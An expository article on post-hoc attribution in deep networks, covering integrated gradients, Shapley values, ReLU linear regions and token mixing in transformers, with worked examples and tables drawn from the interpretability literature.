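# Information entanglement across the layers of deep networks and the limits of post-hoc attribution

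## What an attribution is and when it is exact

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It turns an input (an image, a bank customer's records, a stretch of text) into an output through a sequence of many simple steps, and training tunes the adjustable values until the outputs come out right on examples. Neither training nor running the network records why it produced a particular output. An attribution is an attempt to explain one output numerically, by dividing it among the things that went into it and giving each a score. For example, a doctor might want to know which region of a scan led a network to report a tumour, or an engineer might want to know which internal part of a language model produced a wrong date.

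Credit for a deep network's output is hard to divide among its inputs because the network combines them repeatedly, so by the last steps most internal values depend on most of the input. People call such a network "entangled", a word that has no standard definition and covers at least four different situations. For one family of models, however, credit can be divided exactly, and this gives a standard for judging the rest.

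### The parts of a network

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and computes each output in two steps. It first forms a weighted sum, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, where the weights wⱼᵢ and the constant bⱼ (the bias) come from training. It then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to zⱼ. A very common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each resulting value is called a neuron.

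Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a few more parts, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. At each token's position, a running list of numbers called the residual stream then passes up through the layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the residual stream instead of replacing it. This addition is called a residual connection.

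Two kinds of block supply the updates. An attention head carries information from token to token by taking a weighted average of information from the current position and earlier ones, with weights it computes anew for each text. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and contains the neurons. A final matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task.

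### What receives the credit, and when

Input attribution gives a score to each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a token or a column in a table. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it for a network f, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′, which represents absence. The attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output f(x), relative to x′. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that people already make this kind of comparison when they blame a cause, because they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggested a black image as the baseline for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text.

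Component attribution gives the scores to internal parts: neurons, attention heads, whole layers. In a transformer it has a natural starting point, because every part contributes to the residual stream by addition. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum, with W for the final matrix:

logits = Σ (attention-head outputs)·W + Σ (feed-forward outputs)·W + (token embedding)·W

Each part therefore has a direct contribution that can be read from the sum. Real transformers also rescale the stream at several points, but the sum still holds if the scale factor is treated as a constant. However, the sum covers only the last step. The output of a head in layer 20 depends on what earlier layers have added, so a part with a small direct contribution can still matter a great deal through its effect on later parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic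 Interpretability* (2025) covers data attribution alongside these two kinds. Data attribution credits the training examples that shaped the model, so it concerns how the model was formed rather than how it produced a particular output.

Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a finished model and played no role in its training. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is structured or trained so that its own computation yields the scores. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) compares the two approaches. Post-hoc methods can't harm a model's performance, often carry over from one model to another, and suit court cases and bank audits, where people ask for an explanation after the model has been built. Critics reply that these methods often give false explanations, and they doubt that a model not designed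 for explanation will yield a good one. But each inherently interpretable design tends to fit only one task, and someone still has to verify that it is interpretable. Attention weights, for example, come straight from the model's computation and look like a list of which tokens mattered, yet papers testing them have reached contradictory conclusions.

### The linear model

If a model is a single weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b (y = w·x + b for short), then feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ relative to a zero baseline. The bias b is the output when every feature is zero, so it belongs to no feature. Relative to another baseline x′, feature i contributes wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

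*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. The weights alone would rank the investments the other way round, because an extra dollar in x₂ returns almost ten times as much. The paper calls the weights a local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a small change in a feature. It calls each weight times its input a global attribution, which describes how much of the output is due to the feature being there at all. Explaining a prediction usually requires a global attribution.

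The products are exact in that setting any subset of the features to zero changes the output by exactly the sum of that subset's scores, and no score wᵢxᵢ depends on any other feature.

Exact scores may not be informative. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputed the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks aren't. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too big for anyone to hold in mind, and a model with heavily engineered inputs may give exact scores for quantities that mean nothing to a reader. The weights can also be fragile. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The scores are exact in both models, but neither is enough to determine how vaccination affects a person's flu risk.

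### Four rules for other functions

There are several competing attribution rules for nonlinear functions. Nearly all of them give the same result on a linear model, though for slightly different reasons.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A linear model has slope wᵢ everywhere, so multiplying the slope by the input gives wᵢxᵢ. In a deep network, the slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so the resulting attribution can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x receives zero attribution even though it caused the entire rise in the output.

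Integrated gradients, which they proposed as the remedy, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the tiny network, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. In a linear model the slope is constant, so a zero baseline again gives wᵢxᵢ.

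The scores from integrated gradients always satisfy

Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

and this property is completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of the contributions from the separate features, and a rate of change added up over the whole line gives the total change. Gradient times input has no such guarantee.

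Single removal sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the network again and takes the difference:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

On a linear model exactly one term drops out. Ancona and colleagues use this rule with a zero baseline under the name Occlusion-1.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Let N be the set of all n features and let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are present. Then feature i receives

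φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The attribution to feature i is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all orders of adding the features one at a time. In a linear model, adding feature i changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, regardless of which features were added before it. The rule is complete because the changes in every order add up to the whole change in the output. An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets of the features, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible beyond about twenty features.

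Shapley values can differ from the exact attribution even for a linear model, because their formula leaves open how to define v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. One option is to set the absent features to baseline values, and another is to average the output over the data given the present features. The two options agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model is y = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁, with an average of zero. Knowing x₂ is then as good as knowing x₁, so averaging over the data gives x₂ half the credit even though its weight is zero. The exact attribution for a linear model describes only the function, while the data-averaging version also depends on the statistics of the data.

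Attribution rules can give different scores for the same output. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical network that recognises study rooms with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The book contributes 3 by itself, and the remaining 2 requires all three objects. The paper works out the book's score under single removal and the Shapley value, and the other entries follow from the formulas.

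| Rule (zero baseline) | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Single removal | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |

Single removal counts the joint effect three times, once for each object whose absence would destroy it. The two complete rules count it once and split it equally among the three objects. The equal split is a convention, because nothing in the function itself assigns a third of it to the lamp.

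Complete rules can also disagree with each other. For min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Their paper argued that a short list of axioms singles out integrated gradients, but later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and characterises the method using other sets of axioms. The Shapley value is likewise the only rule that satisfies its own axioms, once v is fixed, so choosing between the two rules means choosing between sets of axioms.

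The attribution also depends on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature; with (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Each result is correct for its baseline.

### Faithfulness

Completeness constrains only the total of the attributions, so a rule that gave the lamp 5 and the other two objects nothing would satisfy it. People also want explanations to be faithful, which most writers define loosely as reflecting the model's real reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, August 2026) reduces faithfulness to two testable conditions. Both are relative to a chosen set of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's input or internal values, such as replacing a token with a mask.

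Their first condition is that the predicted and actual effects of an intervention agree. Let Δ be the change in the logit when someone actually makes the intervention, and let Δ̂ be the change that the scores predict without running the altered model. The condition is |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a stated tolerance.

The other condition, validity, requires that training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. Masking a word meets this condition if the model was trained to fill in masked words. If the word is instead replaced with a zero vector, and training never included such replacements, the model must extrapolate. The measured change may then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the word is.

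Agreement depends heavily on which interventions one considers. In the study-room example, single removal perfectly predicts the loss of any one object, by construction. But if the desk and the lamp are removed together, its scores predict a drop of 4, while the Shapley value and integrated gradients predict 1⅓, and the real drop is 2. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that five rules, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and single removal, predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task in question. The second case occurred in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where all the rules gave equivalent scores and predicted the effect of removing groups of almost every size, as if each word counted independently of its context.

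Validity is the more debatable condition. A linear model can fail it because its training data may never have contained a zero for some feature, yet its scores still perfectly predict the effect of setting that feature to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that unnatural inputs are less of a concern for models this simple. They are a real concern for a deep network, which may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Guide Labs trains its own language model on masked text, so its training data includes masked states. Madsen and colleagues at the company include agreement and validity among the five conditions in their definition of an inherently interpretable model.

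### Four meanings of entanglement

Mixing means combining several inputs in one internal value. For example, an attention head's output at the tenth token can draw on all nine tokens before it, and the next layer combines these outputs again. Mixing can invalidate any attribution that treats an internal position as a stand-in for the input at that position, as when someone reads a late layer's attention weights as scores for the original tokens. But mixing alone doesn't make input attribution inexact. Ten layers of weighted sums without activation functions can mix every input into every internal value, yet they are equivalent to a single linear model, which has exact scores.

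Interaction is an effect of several inputs or components together that is not the sum of their separate effects, such as the 2 that appears only when book, desk and lamp are all present. The rules in the table disagree because of interaction. It affects input attribution most directly, but it affects component attribution just as much when components act jointly. Ancona and colleagues trace the problem to a shortage of degrees of freedom. Three objects have three scores, but there are seven groups of objects that could be removed, and if the objects interact, there may be no three scores that fit all seven results.

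In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap in the same neurons. A feature here is a property that the network represents internally, such as a topic or a tone. This overlap is a problem for component attribution at the level of single neurons, because even a perfectly accurate score for a neuron may not show which of the neuron's features produced it.

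Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job. Component attribution by ablation switches off or replaces a component and measures how the output changes. Redundancy can make the result misleading, because a component that contributed to the output can score close to zero when another takes over.

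## How weights and nonlinearities mix inputs

Introductions to the field usually say that deep networks are hard to explain because they have too many parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts) and because they are nonlinear. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) states that deep models have "millions or even billions of parameters", which makes it nearly impossible to understand fully how each one contributes to a decision, and lists nonlinearity as a further cause. We can test the two reasons separately. Input attribution is exact for a network with a billion parameters and no nonlinearity, but ambiguous for a network with three parameters and one nonlinearity.

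### Stacked linear layers are one layer

Take a network without activation functions. Its first layer computes h₁ = W₁x + b₁, where the matrix W₁ holds the layer's weights, and its second layer computes h₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂. Substituting one into the other gives

h₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix and the second bracket is a single list of constants, so the two layers are equivalent to one. Any number of further layers can be merged in the same way. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, point out that a linear network therefore gains no expressive power from depth.

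This holds for linear networks of any size. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, eleven hidden layers of 10,000 neurons and one output. It has about 1.01 billion weights, and every hidden neuron can depend on every input. But the product of all its matrices is a row of 1,000 numbers wᵢ, one per input, and the exact scores are wᵢxᵢ, as in any linear model. Computing the row from the output backward, one matrix at a time, takes about one multiplication per weight, roughly the work of running the network once.

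Depth does change how a linear network learns. Saxe and colleagues found that its training error can stay on a plateau for a long time and then drop suddenly, and that it learns strong relationships between input and output sooner than weak ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) likewise contrasts the simple functions these networks can represent with the complicated way they learn. These findings concern training, though, and the trained network still computes a linear function.

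The claim about parameters is more accurate if one reads it literally, as a claim about what each parameter or internal part contributes. Consider two networks with two hidden neurons each:

- Network A has h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 3h₁ + h₂.
- Network B has h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and y = 4h₁ + 2h₂.

Both networks compute y = 4x₁ + 2x₂, so at the input (1, 1) x₁ gets a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 2 in each. The hidden neurons contribute 6 and 0 in network A, but 4 and 2 in network B. Input attribution has one answer here because it depends only on the function. Component attribution also depends on how the network computes the function, and even a linear network can compute the same function in infinitely many ways.

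### Masks that depend on the input

Applying a ReLU amounts to multiplying a positive number by 1 and a negative one by 0. For a whole layer, these ones and zeros form a mask. Write D₁(x) for the first hidden layer's mask, as a matrix with the ones and zeros on its diagonal, and D₂(x) for the second layer's. A network with two hidden layers is then

f(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁ x + b(x)

where b(x) collects everything that comes from the biases. The weight matrices are the same for every input. Only the masks change, and as long as they stay fixed, the whole product collapses into one row of effective weights, exactly as in a linear network.

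In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced OpenBox, a method for explaining networks whose activation functions are made of straight pieces. OpenBox records which neurons are on for a given input, then multiplies out the matrices to get the linear classifier that the network applies to that input. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off neurons share the same classifier and fill a convex polytope, a region of the input space with flat sides and no dents. Chu and colleagues call their explanations exact because the classifier is mathematically identical to the network inside the region, and consistent because any two inputs in the region get the same explanation. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such regions, and their effective weights change continuously with the input.

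The effective weights of a ReLU network are its slopes at x, so multiplying each one by its input gives the gradient times input attribution rule. This does not settle input attribution, because the effective weights are valid only in the region containing x where the masks stay the same, and a baseline such as a black image usually lies in another region with different masks.

The bias term b(x) depends on the input, unlike the bias of a linear model, because it contains only the biases that reach the output through active neurons. Part of b(x) is therefore an effect of the features, but gradient times input omits b(x) entirely.

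The regions can also be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the average distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest region boundary. It stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of neurons. So as a network grows, each exact local explanation covers a smaller neighbourhood.

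### Eight million paths

The effective weight of an input is also the sum of the weights of its active paths. A path runs from the input to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and it is active if every neuron on it is on. Its weight is the product of all the weights along the way. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) used this sum in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to analyse how slopes vary from input to input.

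A network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons has 200³ = 8 million paths from one input to one output. Only 2 × 200² = 80,000 weights connect the hidden layers, and each lies on 200 of these paths. The path weights are therefore far from independent, and multiplying the weight matrices sums them without listing each one.

*Deep Gated Networks* (2020) notes that every path in a linear network is active for every input. Each input feature therefore has one fixed effective weight, and the number of paths is no obstacle to attribution. In a ReLU network, the masks select a different set of paths for different inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input turns on half the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. In the example, each input then has 1 million active paths, but the two inputs share only 125,000 of them, even though the weights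 are identical. Each further layer halves the shared fraction, which is why slopes in deep networks can look like noise. The half and the quarter are averages for untrained networks that rescale the values in each layer, and inputs to trained networks may share more paths.

### How many regions networks have

The three layers of 200 neurons have 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰) conceivable mask patterns, but most never occur for any input. The patterns that do occur correspond to regions of input space, so counting the regions shows how many different linear models one network contains.

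Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. A later neuron's boundary is flat within each existing region but bends where it crosses an earlier boundary, because the effective weights change there. A bent boundary can cross the same line several times, so depth can multiply the number of regions. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a 2014 result by Montúfar and colleagues that, for a network with n₀ inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, some choice of weights produces at least p^(n₀h) regions, where p is n/n₀ rounded down. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, that is 16⁶, or about 17 million. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) states that the maximum number of regions is exponentially larger for a deep network than for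 a shallow one with the same number of parameters.

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also derives an upper limit on the number of regions along a straight line. On any stretch of the line where the earlier masks are fixed, a neuron's weighted sum changes linearly, so it can cross zero at most once. A layer of n neurons therefore cuts each stretch into at most n + 1 pieces, and multiplying n + 1 across the layers gives the limit for the whole network. For three layers of 32 neurons, the limit is 33³ = 35,937.

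Real networks have far fewer regions than these figures. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions before and during training in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), including on tasks designed to reward many regions, such as memorising random labels. Qi and colleagues counted the regions of a similar network exactly inside a square. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) gives estimates for larger networks.

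| Network | Theoretical figure | Count | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 32, along a line through digit images | at most 35,937 | about 96 | Hanin and Rolnick |
| 3 layers of 32, two inputs, whole plane | 17 million attainable | about 4,600 before training | Hanin and Rolnick |
| 3 layers of 32, two inputs, inside a square | 17 million attainable | 1,151 before training, 41 to 4,341 during it | Qi and colleagues |
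| 2 layers of 128 | at most 66 million | about 4,400 | *The Geometry of ReLU Networks* |
| 4 layers of 128 | at most 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 7,060 | *The Geometry of ReLU Networks* |

Along a line through input space, the number of regions is close to the number of neurons, as if each neuron switched about once. On a plane, it is close to half the square of the number of neurons. Depth itself has little effect in either case. Hanin and Rolnick explain that a neuron adds many regions only if its value crosses the threshold many times, which requires slopes that are very large or very finely coordinated. Their theorem covers networks with random weights, under conditions on the slopes and biases. The evidence for trained networks comes from experiments on small, fully connected ones. Hanin and Rolnick expect residual and convolutional networks to behave similarly but had not verified the details.

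Some networks have huge numbers of regions, but they are fragile. Telgarsky's construction produces a sawtooth curve with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, so 64 neurons give over a million teeth. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to the weights and biases of such a network, most of the pieces disappeared. Training also doesn't easily find networks with many regions, even when they would help. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce curves made of a known number of straight pieces. By their theorem, four pieces need at least 2 neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108. For curves with 24 or 32 pieces, no network of up to 192 neurons succeeded. When networks were trained to memorise 10,000 random labels, training failed and the number of regions fell to a few dozen.

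These low counts are for lines and planes, and counts can be much higher in a full input space. In Hanin and Rolnick's theorem, the average number of regions can grow like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, even a single hidden layer generally produces every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons. A digit image has 784 pixels, so 96 neurons in one layer would cut the space of images into 2⁹⁶ regions, about 8 × 10²⁸. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes exact counts over the whole range of pixel values, for networks with only 22 hidden neurons.

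The number of linear regions that affect a score depends on the attribution rule. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a zero baseline, this line is the same kind that Hanin and Rolnick used in their digit experiments, which ran through the all-zero input and a training image. In their 96-neuron network, the slope takes only about a hundred different values between the two, and each pixel's score is a weighted average of those values multiplied by the pixel's value. The Shapley value instead compares inputs with every subset of pixels removed. An image with 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ subsets, and the resulting inputs may lie in a vast number of different regions.

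### One unit in full

The smallest network on which attribution rules disagree has a single neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

For the input (1, 1), the weighted sum is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the output is 1. For the baseline (0, 0), the sum is −2, so the output is 0. The scores must account for this difference of 1 in the output.

Gradient times input uses the slopes at (1, 1), where the neuron is on and the function is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. Multiplying the slopes, 1 and 2, by the inputs gives scores of (1, 2).

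Single removal sets one input to zero at a time. Setting x₁ to zero makes the weighted sum 0, and setting x₂ to zero makes it −1. In both cases the output drops by 1, to 0, so the scores are (1, 1).

Integrated gradients moves along the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The weighted sum there is 3α − 2, which is positive only when α exceeds ⅔, so the neuron is on for the last third of the path. The slopes are 1 and 2 while it is on and 0 while it is off, so the average slopes, and therefore the scores, are (⅓, ⅔).

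The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders of adding the features. In either order, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 1, so x₁ and x₂ each get ½.

Without the ReLU, the output goes from −2 at the baseline to 1 at the input, a change of 3, and all four rules give (1, 2). The weights, the input and the baseline are the same as before. Changing the bias shows when the ReLU matters:

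| | No ReLU, bias −2 | ReLU, bias −2 | ReLU, bias −1 | ReLU, bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Single removal | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 2) | (⅓, ⅔) | (⅔, 1⅓) | (1, 2) |
| Shapley value | (1, 2) | (½, ½) | (½, 1½) | (1, 2) |
| Change in output | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row measures the interaction between the two inputs:

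f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

With a bias of 0, the ReLU's input is never negative at the points the attribution rules compare, so the neuron behaves like a linear function and the rules agree. With a bias of −2, neither input has any effect alone, so the whole output comes from their interaction. Integrated gradients divides this output in proportion to the weights, while the Shapley value divides it equally.

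A neuron that depends on only one input doesn't create interaction by itself, even if it switches on or off. For f = ReLU(x₁ − ½) + 2x₂ at the same input and baseline, single removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give (½, 2). Gradient times input gives (1, 2) because it uses only the slope at the input. For any sum of separate functions of each input, however curved, the first three rules give each input the change in its own term, so they disagree with each other only when inputs interact.

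Attribution methods disagree substantially in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order.

### What size adds

If a single ReLU is added to the end of the billion-weight linear network, the linear layers still collapse and the network computes ReLU(w·x + b). This is the one-neuron example with 1,000 inputs instead of two, so almost all of the parameters are irrelevant to the difficulty of attribution. Telgarsky's sawtooth, by contrast, has a million linear pieces but uses only 64 neurons. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to attribute an output to the inputs.

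The number of parameters matters indirectly. A larger network usually has more neurons, and each neuron is another possible switch. A person also has more to read, an objection Lipton raised even against large linear models. Whether the neurons in larger models are also harder to interpret is a separate, empirical question.

A single ReLU neuron can make any number of inputs interact. If every input is either 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) outputs 1 when all n inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Setting any one of them to 0 removes the entire output, so this is an interaction among all n inputs. A wider layer can add more separate interactions, because each neuron can respond to its own group of inputs with its own threshold. In a deeper layer, a neuron combines values that already result from interactions, so a feature's effect on it can depend on which earlier neurons are active.

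The number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset with at least two members can have an effect beyond those of its smaller subsets. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,555 possible interactions but only 20 attribution scores. A trained network may use only a small fraction of these interactions, just as it has far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum.

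Attention is another source of interaction in transformers. An attention head multiplies the information from each token by a weight that also depends on the text, and multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input generally creates interaction, even without a threshold.

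## Measured mixing of tokens in transformers

An attention head in the first layer of a transformer operates on the embeddings of single tokens. If it puts a weight of 0.8 on position 3, most of its weighted average comes from the third token. In the second layer, position 3 holds the third token's embedding plus the first layer's update, which can contain information from many other tokens. Each later layer mixes these vectors again. A weight of 0.8 on position 3 in layer 12 therefore applies to a mixture of tokens whose contents can't be determined from the weight.

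Residual connections slow the mixing, because a token's own embedding remains one term in the sum at its position. How much that term still matters in late layers depends on what the model has learned, so researchers have to measure it.

### Early figures from BERT

An early measurement comes from Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They studied BERT-Base, a 12-layer model from 2018 in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. They ran 408 sentence pairs through the model, with an average length of 58 tokens. For the state eⱼ at position j after a given layer, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input embedding xᵢ, and converted the responses into shares:

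cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The bars stand for the overall size of the slopes. The shares at each position sum to 1.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has the largest share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

After the last layer, a typical token still contributes about six times as much at its own position as it would if all 58 tokens contributed equally (1.7% each). Most of the context comes from nearby words, although the share from distant words grows in later layers. Attention can reach distant tokens as easily as near ones, so BERT must have learned from text to rely more on nearby words.

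The measure is itself a gradient attribution, so the evidence is somewhat circular. Someone who distrusts gradients because networks mix their inputs can't treat these percentages as independent proof of the mixing. The percentages are shares of sensitivity to small changes (a local attribution, in the terms of Ancona and colleagues), so they don't measure how much of a state would disappear if a token were absent. The direction of the decline is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

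### Different weights, same output

Even within a single layer, attention weights are hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them, and they proved that the weights are not identifiable for long texts.

At one position, a head's output is a weighted sum a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ, where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j and tⱼ is the vector the head would output if it gave that position all its attention. These vectors lie in a space with at most d dimensions, where d is the head dimension (64 in BERT-Base). If there are more than d tokens, some of the vectors are combinations of others, and the weights can change in at least n − d independent ways without changing the sum. The weights must also add up to 1, which reduces that number by at most one. Attention weights are strictly positive, so they stay positive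 if the change is small enough. Whenever n − d is greater than 1, infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output. With 128 tokens, a BERT-Base head's weights at one position can vary in at least 63 independent directions.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if the head dimension is 1 and three tokens contribute the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) both give an output of 1. Judged by weight, the middle token is the least important in the first set and the most important in the second, but the later layers receive the same number.

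The proof undermines the inference that if a head put most of its weight on a position, that position determined what the head passed on. It doesn't make the weights arbitrary, because the network computes one definite set of them. The same argument applies to models that read only from left to right, at any position that can attend to more than d + 1 tokens.

To fix this, the paper proposes effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the small example, both sets of weights become (0, 0.2, 0.4). They still give an output of 1, and the token that contributes 0 now gets no weight. But they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative, so we can't read them as percentages of attention.

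In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. The difference can change how attention patterns are interpreted. Earlier work found that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the marker that separates two sentences, but this pattern disappears in effective attention because it lies in the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output.

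### Tracing attention back to the tokens

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to convert attention between positions into attention to the original tokens. Both start with a layer's matrix of attention weights W, averaged over its heads, and give the residual connection half the total weight:

A = ½W + ½I

Here I is the identity matrix, which assigns each position entirely to itself.

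Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer upward. Each entry of the product adds up all the routes from a token to a position, and the contribution of a route is the product of the weights along it. Take two tokens and three layers, with every position attending equally to both tokens. Every entry of W is ½, so a position keeps ½ + ¼ = 0.75 of its own content in one layer and takes 0.25 from the other position. After the second layer, its own token's share is

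0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The second term is information that went to the other position and came back. After the third layer, the first token's share at the first position is 0.5625, and it approaches one half as layers are added. A head in a fourth layer that put all its attention on the first position would receive a mixture of 56% first token and 44% second token.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow between a position and a token. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, after two layers, the flow is 1 to a position's own token and 0.5 to the other. The two numbers needn't sum to 1, because the method calculates each flow separately.

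Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the results with blank-out scores, which measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when an "unknown" marker replaces a single token. This is single removal with the marker as the baseline. The table shows rank correlations with these scores, averaged over 2,000 examples.

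| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

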